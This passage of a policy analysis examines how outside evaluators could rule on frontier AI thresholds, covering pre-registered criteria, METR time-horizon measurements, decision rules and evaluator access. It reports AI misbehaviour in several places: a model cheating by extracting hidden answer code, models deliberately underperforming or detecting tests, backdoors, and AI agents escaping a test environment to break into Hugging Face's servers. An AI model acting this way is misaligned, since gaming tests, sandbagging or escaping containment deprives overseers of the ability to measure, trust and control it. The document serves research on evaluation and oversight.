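Some of the time gained could also be lost afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to unusually rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades them and development can then catch up to where it would have been. Raising a cap gradually avoids lifting the limit suddenly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits because nobody can tell in advance when a slowdown will be most valuable. It proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a separate limit on single training runs.

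If a limit can change, someone has to decide when to change it. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. The agency would presumably do so because it believed the models had become more dangerous, and it would need a risk assessment to support the decision.

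## Can the decision criteria be fixed in advance?

An agency that wants to lengthen a waiting period because models have become more dangerous needs a way to tell whether they have. It could use pre-registered criteria, which are tests, cut-offs and decision rules that an evaluator records before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome before it starts, so that they cannot pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Pre-registration would restrain both a lenient developer and a hostile official, because neither could change the criteria after seeing a model's results.

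Few developers have gone far in fixing their decision criteria in advance. METR's survey of safety policies found that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. OpenAI sets test scores in advance but uses them only to inform its judgement. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it can adapt them as the science develops. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to define "measurable" risk tiers, while California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds.

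### What an evaluator would have to write down

A cut-off alone is not enough, because two evaluators could apply the same one to the same model and disagree. Complete criteria would cover six things:

1. The tests, meaning which tasks, in which version, and how to score them if the model cheats.
2. The effort spent drawing out the model's abilities, including its tools, its computing budget and the number of attempts it gets.
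3. The cut-off, or the score at which the threshold counts as crossed.
4. The treatment of uncertainty, meaning whether the evaluator compares the cut-off with its best estimate or with one end of the error range.
5. The deadline for a ruling, and what happens if the evaluator misses it.
6. Who may amend any of these, and when.

The criteria should specify how much effort goes into testing, because a half-hearted test produces a low score. OpenAI aims to test a version of each model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools available. It still regards the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may bring out more capability later. An outside evaluator could do the same, but people can disagree about which tools are best, so the criteria would need to name a minimum set of tools and a minimum budget.

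Deadlines for evaluations have to be realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of its standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and should in theory take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs by hand.

Some amendments to the criteria will be necessary. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical mistake in its own analysis, and correcting it lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size could lower a model's result from 400 hours to 320 and move it across a cut-off. A ruling should not rest on a known error, but a developer waiting for one would have an incentive to look for errors whose correction would help it. One solution is to let the evaluator correct mistakes at any time, provided that it publishes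 the results with and without the correction, and to apply new tests or cut-offs only to models whose training starts after the change. The developer should not have the power to amend the criteria, because its changes would raise the same suspicion as Anthropic's July revision of its own threshold.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement

The threshold at which AI takes over AI research is probably the hardest to write criteria for. OpenAI's framework calls a model Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate that research, and gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (OpenAI's example is four weeks), and doing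 so "sustainably for several months".

The framework names no test for the leading indicator, and "superhuman" could mean several things. Models are already much better at some parts of research than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Suppose a future model writes research code better than anyone alive but chooses poor experiments.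 A developer could say it is not a superhuman research scientist, a critic could say it is close enough to be dangerous, and the framework would not settle the disagreement.

The indicator also comes late for an early warning sign. A model that already outperforms the best human researchers could speed up its successor's development before anyone finishes evaluating it.

The lagging indicator, a fifth of the time needed for "equivalent progress", means little without a unit of progress, even though the number makes it look more precise. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI benchmarks with temperature. An extra benchmark point can be a trivial gain or an enormous one, unlike an extra degree Celsius, which is always the same increase. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but they are much worse at showing that the gap between two new models equals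 the gap between o1 and o3.

Measurements of acceleration have the same problem. Epoch AI found signs of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. For another measure, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect much. METR had far better access when it studied Anthropic, and estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interval around that estimate was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With the same proportional error, an estimate of five times the earlier pace would have an interval of about 3.3 to 7.5. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very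 unsure how to combine it.

The word "causing" is also open to dispute, since METR and Tadepalli already disagree about how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI and how much from extra computing power. The framework also doesn't define "several months". If it means six, a company moving at five times its 2024 pace would make 30 months' worth of progress before the indicator was met.

Vague criteria have already produced a public disagreement over another Critical threshold, the one for cyber. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted several AI safety experts who thought a recent hack by OpenAI's models showed the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI made its preliminary finding on Astra two weeks later. The cyber definition is fairly concrete and refers to attacks on "hardened" targets, but outsiders still could not use it to establish whether OpenAI's finding was late.

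Even if everyone agreed that the threshold had been crossed, OpenAI's halt might not last, because its adjustment clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and must share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so lowering that standard could end the halt sooner.

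The reasoning behind the clause works for some dangers. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a known biological weapon, restricting OpenAI's model prevents little. But with self-improvement, much of the danger comes from how a company uses its own model internally. A second company whose research moves faster than it can supervise adds to the danger created by the first. The clause also makes the outcome depend on a rival's model and safeguards, which no test of OpenAI's model can measure. Pre-registered criteria could drop the clause for self-improvement, or at least have the external evaluator decide whether its conditions are met.

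### The two-month red line

Critics of the framework would replace both indicators with one number, requiring developers to halt once METR's 50% time horizon passed two months (334 hours, at 167 working hours a month). They chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. They admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but think it matters more that somebody commits to one.

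To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the successful times. It then has the model try each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

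METR measures time horizons on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The human completion times come from people new to the task, much like freelancers starting a contract. A two-month horizon therefore would not mean that a model could do two months of an employee's job. The horizon also does not measure how long the model itself works, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

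The measurements published in the first half of 2026 show how uncertain the number can be:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
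| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. None was longer than 30 hours, as METR (2026) pointed out in March, so the proposed cut-off was 11 times as long as the longest task. Few of the long tasks had also been timed with people: when METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

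The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a single evaluation in June. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, which is its standard method, even the upper end of the interval is far below 334 hours. If it discards those runs, the interval includes 334 hours and extends to more than five years of work. Evaluators would therefore have needed a rule for cheating before they could apply the two-month line to this model, and choosing that rule after seeing the results would have meant choosing the verdict.

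METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it was also the kind of holistic judgement that the critics want to replace.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November with a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance of it exceeding about 40 hours. If task length kept doubling at the reported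 rate from 40 hours, it would reach 334 hours in about 11 months.

A longer suite helps, but a measurement near two months needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Timing two people on each of 50 two-month (334-hour) tasks would take 33,400 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. Even if everyone worked at once, the timing would take two months, during which the frontier would advance by about half. METR can estimate task lengths instead, as it already does, but then the ruling would depend partly on guesses about how long the work takes.

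More tasks would not remove every source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

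Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on such tidy tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio for OpenAI also held at 50% success, a two-month horizon on METR's scale would correspond to about ten hours of real research work. The ratios are rough because Naam had to infer some of the METR figures from a different index. But even a gap a third as large would mean that the red line could stop a developer well before its models automated research. The critics might accept that, since they want an early trigger, but they would then need to defend two months as a safety margin.

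ErnestScribbler's results suggest a possible way to improve OpenAI's lagging indicator. The time horizons changed a good deal between versions of the analysis, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An evaluator could therefore define progress as growth in the time horizon and set a cut-off for its speed. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or one about every seven months. Five times that pace would be a doubling every six weeks. This would not answer Lewis's objection, because a doubling is still not a true unit of capability, but everyone would know in advance what the evaluator would calculate. But the evaluator would need several new models to establish such a fast trend, and the indicator would still lag.

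### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an evaluator has a suite that works at this range. Its cut-off is 334 hours. It estimates a new model's time horizon at 150 hours, with a 95% interval from 60 to 400. Three simple rules give these answers:

| Rule: pause if this figure passes 334 hours | Figure | Ruling now | When the rule would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
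| Lower bound | 60 hours | Continue | In almost 9 months |
| Estimate | 150 hours | Continue | In about 4 months |
| Upper bound | 400 hours | Pause | Already triggered |

The last column assumes that successive models double the time horizon every 3.5 months and that the interval grows in proportion. The estimate has to grow by a factor of 2.23 (334/150), which is 1.15 doublings and takes about four months. Under the lower-bound rule, the estimate would have reached about 830 hours, or five months of work, before anyone had to stop.

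A general rule lies behind the earlier cut-offs of 5% for society and 20% for a self-interested developer, and the evaluator can use it to choose here. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A pause is a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Carrying on is a mistake only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is pM. Pausing is better when

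pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, M = 9F and the right-hand side is F/(10F), or 10%. The evaluator should trigger a pause once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

In the hypothetical case, the chance that the threshold has been crossed is about 5%, assuming the interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The evaluator would therefore let the developer continue, but would change its answer within a month, when the next models raised the estimate to about 180 hours. The upper-bound rule is stricter and would already require a pause, because it applies once the probability reaches 2.5%. That makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on the estimate treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The lower-bound rule treats a false alarm as 39 times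 as bad as a miss, which seems strange when a miss could lead to catastrophe.

With this formula, a legislature or an agency can decide in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is a question of values, and leave the evaluator to estimate the probability. Under the formula, a short, reversible pause can be justified on weaker evidence than a long one because it lowers F. M is harder to set because nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a runaway in AI research, and the ratio people choose will reflect how worried they already were. Writing the ratio down at least stops them from changing it for a particular company.

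The rule also depends on how often the evaluator tests. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to put an upper limit on what the company might achieve over the following six months, because results for the current model are weak evidence about the models that will replace it before the next assessment. At a 3.5-month doubling time, the horizon more than triples in six months. An evaluator that tests twice a year and wants to act before the horizon reaches 334 hours would have to act on an estimate of about 100 hours. If it tested monthly, it could wait until the estimate reached about 270 hours.

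### Training to the test, and tests that age

Publishing a criterion in advance gives developers a chance to game it. If a high score on a test of dangerous ability triggers a pause, a developer has a reason to keep its model's score low. It might teach the model to fail the tested tasks while keeping its skill at similar ones, or stop looking for better prompts once the score was safely below the threshold. People usually worry about the opposite, that a developer will train its model to score well, as Hassabis does about his proposed standards body. Developers now have a reason to want high scores, because long time horizons are good publicity, but that would change if crossing a threshold set a company's work back by months.

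Held-out tests, which the developer never sees, make both kinds of training harder. METR already keeps some tasks private. It also prepares each model's tools on a small development set, then tests the model on a separate, larger one. If a model scores much higher on public tasks than on private ones, this would suggest that the developer had trained on the public ones. Evaluators can also look for scores that bunch just below the cut-off, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. Held-out tests do not stop a developer from training on the same general kind of problem, and they become less useful over time because each use risks exposing them. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens any criterion based on their behaviour.

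A fixed test also becomes outdated as models improve. METR introduced its first test suite in March 2025 and enlarged it in January 2026. By 8 May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it released a longer suite. If a statute had named the January suite, the best model would have exceeded the range that suite could measure reliably within about three months.

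The criteria could schedule revisions of the test suite in advance, with a date for each and a named body to carry it out, so that nobody could demand a new test in the middle of a dispute. The evaluator would run several older models on the old and new suites and restate the cut-off if their scores shifted. Revision can also make the estimates more precise. The January enlargement, which added more long tasks, lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But revisions have to be frequent enough to keep up with the models. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a suite revised annually would need tasks ten times as long as those at the frontier when it was introduced.

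### The burden of proof

When the results are unclear, someone still has to bear the risk of a wrong decision. Under most current policies the public bears it, because the developer can continue unless it finds that its model has crossed the threshold. A presumption of crossing would reverse this by treating the model as over the threshold until the evidence showed that it was not, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their models in 2025. OpenAI's framework has a related rule for models that deliberately underperform in tests. If OpenAI can't find a way to bring out their real ability, it may assume a conservative upper bound.

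A presumption that unclear results mean a pause would give developers a reason to want the best measurement they could get. A developer that may continue when the results are unclear has little reason to pay for longer tasks or give an evaluator more time. The presumption also covers a missed deadline or a refusal to provide data, which no probability formula can resolve.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the case against an upper-bound rule, which would require a halt if the upper bound of a model's estimate passed the threshold. Suppose that this rule had been in force in June with a two-month threshold, and that the criteria had told METR to discard runs with cheating. Sol's upper bound of 11,400 hours would have triggered a halt, although METR thought the model was not far ahead of others and could not automate AI research. As a test suite nears its limit, every strong model produces an unclear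 result. If unclear results were strictly presumed to cross the threshold, all of these models would be stopped because the test could no longer measure them properly.

The consequences could instead come in stages. An unclear result would first trigger a short halt with a fixed end date, while the evaluator ran further tests specified in advance in the criteria. These could include private tasks, trials on real research work and a check of how much recent progress the developer's models had caused. If the probability that the threshold had been crossed was still above the agreed level at the end of the halt, the full pause would begin. The evaluator could clear a model on other evidence, as METR did with Sol, but only if it published an explanation of why the planned test had failed. This procedure still involves some judgement, and it makes the ruling depend on how much of the developer's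 internal evidence the evaluator can see.

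## What access does an outside evaluator need to make a ruling?

A reviewer who has only a developer's risk report, and no access to the model, can still usefully point out gaps in the report's argument. But an evaluator who rules that a model has not crossed a threshold makes a claim about everything the model can do, including things the developer never tested or chose not to show. An evaluator who sees only what the developer provides cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold undetected.

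A short calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Let q be the chance, before testing, that the model has crossed the threshold, and s the chance that the tests would reveal a crossing if there was one. Assume that the tests never cause a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has crossed is still

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

With the earlier 10% cut-off for a pause and a q of 20%, tests that catch half of all crossings leave an 11% chance that the model has crossed the threshold even when they find nothing, so the evaluator should order a pause. Tests that catch 80% of crossings leave about a 5% chance, and the evaluator can clear the model. If q is 50%, the tests have to catch 89% of crossings before a clean result is enough to clear it.

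More access raises s. It also helps the evaluator estimate s, which is hard to do without knowing how the developer trained and tested the model.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what an outsider can miss. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Readers of the public version would have thought the question more settled than Anthropic did. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic conclusion about automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report.

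### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers. They may also get its written reasoning, versions from different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings, including activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

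An outside evaluator needs information about training data, deployment settings, safeguards and the developer's own tests. Developers can disclose each in more or less detail. A developer might only confirm that nothing in its own tests contradicts the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could also describe its test methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

Evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

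The paper combines the three parts into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and written reasoning | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Adds the developer's test methods and more deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
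| AL3 | White-box | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator limited to black-box tests is very unlikely to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), even with the full training data.

Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to types of release, with AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for large jumps in ability. For a threshold ruling, the access needed also depends on whether the evaluator finds that the threshold has been crossed.

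AL1 can be enough to rule that a model has crossed the threshold, because one clear success may settle it. Suppose volunteers with basic scientific training try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. If those who use the helpful-only model succeed and those without it fail, the evaluator has strong evidence of a crossing without looking inside the model. If both groups fail, the cause might be the model's limits or poor prompting. An evaluator with AL1 can therefore clear a model far below the threshold but not one close to it.

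AL2 (grey-box access) lets an evaluator clear some models that are closer to the threshold. If a model fails to break into a well-defended test network, the evaluator can fine-tune it on examples of successful break-ins and try again. A second failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. AL2 also helps with rare behaviour. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 200 answers has an 82% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is, although this works much better for short answers than for long tasks. Even with AL2, the evaluator would have only weak support for ruling that a model is not deliberately failing.

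AL3 suits that ruling best. If a model does badly on a test of AI research, the evaluator can look in its activations for signs that it is holding back, and check the developer's transcripts for times it did better. But white-box methods are the least tested, and an evaluator using AL3 would be relying on them for its most important decision, whether to clear a dangerous model. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open models, and in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed one.

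Even AL3 would not be enough for the threshold on automated AI research as Anthropic and OpenAI define it, because their definitions depend partly on how fast AI is progressing, which no test of a single model can measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic using internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, along with about fifteen interviews. The taxonomy has no category for most of this, so a rule that required only AL3 would leave out the evidence that matters most for this threshold.

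Evaluators may also need to see the training process. Cotra points out that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models before deployment since GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage that included comparisons with pre-release versions. But if a pause commitment covers training, access shortly before release comes too late, and an evaluator would need versions from partway through the run to rule on whether training may continue.

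### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code names three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues think these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

The Code's clearest requirement is on time, where it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most evaluation methods. Where the risk and the method call for it, signatories must also provide the model's specification, its system prompt (its standing instructions), training data, test sets and past results. For monitoring after release, they must give evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. Charnock and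 colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same before release, since the security risks and costs are similar.

A weakness of the lowest standard is that "best practice" means what model providers already accept as good practice. If they all offer only black-box access, that becomes the standard, whether or not it is enough to find a dangerous ability. Meeting the standard does not guarantee compliance, so the AI Office has some room to ask for more. For a binding ruling, "appropriate" access would be better defined as enough to bring the chance of missing a crossing below the agreed cut-off. Evaluators would then need more access to models near a threshold than to those far below it.

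### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had much fuller access to Anthropic than the EU Code requires. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic says it gives this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

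Employee-like access lets the evaluator, rather than the company, choose the evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it explained that the company had supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Documents that staff wrote for their own use are especially valuable because they weren't written to persuade an evaluator, but Anthropic still selected which ones to share. An evaluator who can search the company's systems can find documents that staff didn't think to mention or didn't want to disclose.

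The arrangement also gives METR more time, nearly three times the EU Code's 20 business days. Bot Mutiny reports that METR worked on research speed for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and other reports. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic presented this as a narrow right, but METR said in November that the company could redact "any non-public information" from its assessment, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. These descriptions may differ because METR had started the work two months before the announcement.

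METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. This stops a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion, but outsiders still cannot check the conclusion. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Giving a second evaluator the same access and asking for a separate ruling would partly address this. Anthropic's other evaluators could not easily do this now, because they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

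OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November. It covers Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that study the internal workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | Close to that of the company's risk team | A scope agreed with each assessor |
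| Who can end the access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to required redactions | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Agreed consequence for the model if the company refuses access | None | None |

Using four organisations brings in a wider range of methods, and one can notice what another misses. The agreed scopes are a drawback for a ruling, though, since a sign of danger may fall outside all of them. Delaying a report may be reasonable if it describes a security flaw that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but findings delayed until after a release come too late to affect it.

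Either company can end its arrangement, since no American law requires it to host embedded evaluators. Gyges makes this complaint about Anthropic, and it applies equally to OpenAI. The evaluator's main defence is publicity, because abruptly ending its access would make the company look bad. That may be enough when the company expects a mild report, but it is a much weaker defence when the company expects a ruling that halts training.

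Existing arrangements also give companies less obvious forms of control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information. They then approved which private information METR could disclose. Access to internal models is an advance, since an evaluator that sees only released models cannot rule on internal use. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

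A binding scheme would need a procedure for when a developer refuses to provide evidence. The evaluator could make each request in writing, and the developer would have a few days to comply or to argue before a neutral official that the request was irrelevant or too dangerous. If the developer lost and still refused, the threshold would be presumed crossed until the evaluator got the evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

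Evaluators also need the developer's staff to speak freely, because employees know which documents to look for and which results surprised them. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned an outside evaluator.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and said its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few details. A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had covered reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI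 safety organisation.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports that the letter warned of a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

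Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI went ahead with its embedded assessors a month later, which counts against the idea that it wanted to shut evaluators out. But whoever was right, employees who are unsure what they may tell METR have reason to be more cautious, because saying less is safest for them.

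Staff's fear of talking would do more damage to a ruling than to a published comment. An evaluator who hears nothing worrying in fifteen interviews may be reassured, when the staff are actually afraid to talk. In the earlier notation, s has fallen but the evaluator does not know it. A company that accepted rulings could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may share with the evaluator, letting them speak without a manager present, and having a third party review any dismissal over such a conversation. Confidentiality rules could still apply to everyone outside the arrangement.

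### Theft and leaks

Charnock and colleagues describe other risks of access besides the theft of an evaluator's notes on a model's weaknesses. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Detailed output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access could in some circumstances let someone reconstruct part of the model.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a digital key for using public AI models and used it heavily. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It called them near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents justify strict conditions on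 what evaluators may store, but they are weak evidence against giving evaluators access, since nobody appears to have stolen a developer's secrets.

The most effective protection is to keep the model on the developer's own systems. Evaluators can run many grey-box tests, and some white-box ones, through an interface that never sends them the weights. They can also work on site, as METR does at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues also propose safeguards that other industries already use, such as background checks, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. That seems right for the technical risks, but they base it mainly on comparisons with other industries, where an intruder could rarely copy the company's most valuable product in full.

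Some of these safeguards make a ruling less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need, but if the developer decides what that is, it is again choosing the evidence. Logs show the developer what the evaluator is examining, and the developer may learn the questions in private tests run on its computers. A separate security team could keep the logs and hide them from the people who train the model. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments in which neither side sees the other's secrets, would be better still. But they require all parties to be online at once, and privacy-preserving tools of this kind are not yet efficient enough for very large computations.

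An evaluator can also leak information without copying anything. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally carry an idea about training from one company to the other. Using a separate team for each company would reduce that risk but make it harder to apply the same standard to both, unless a third team saw both sets of findings but not the underlying secrets.

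Access also takes up the developer's staff time, since staff must supervise evaluators and set up and run these protections. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would help. Access is wasted on evaluators who cannot use it. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, and its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

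## What outside evaluators found when they checked developers' conclusions

An outside evaluator would change little if it always agreed with the developer, even if it had excellent access. The best evidence on how often an evaluator would agree comes from METR, which published five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. Anthropic did not have to follow any of these reviews, but they show where a competent outsider looking at much of the same evidence disagreed with it.

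### The May 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6

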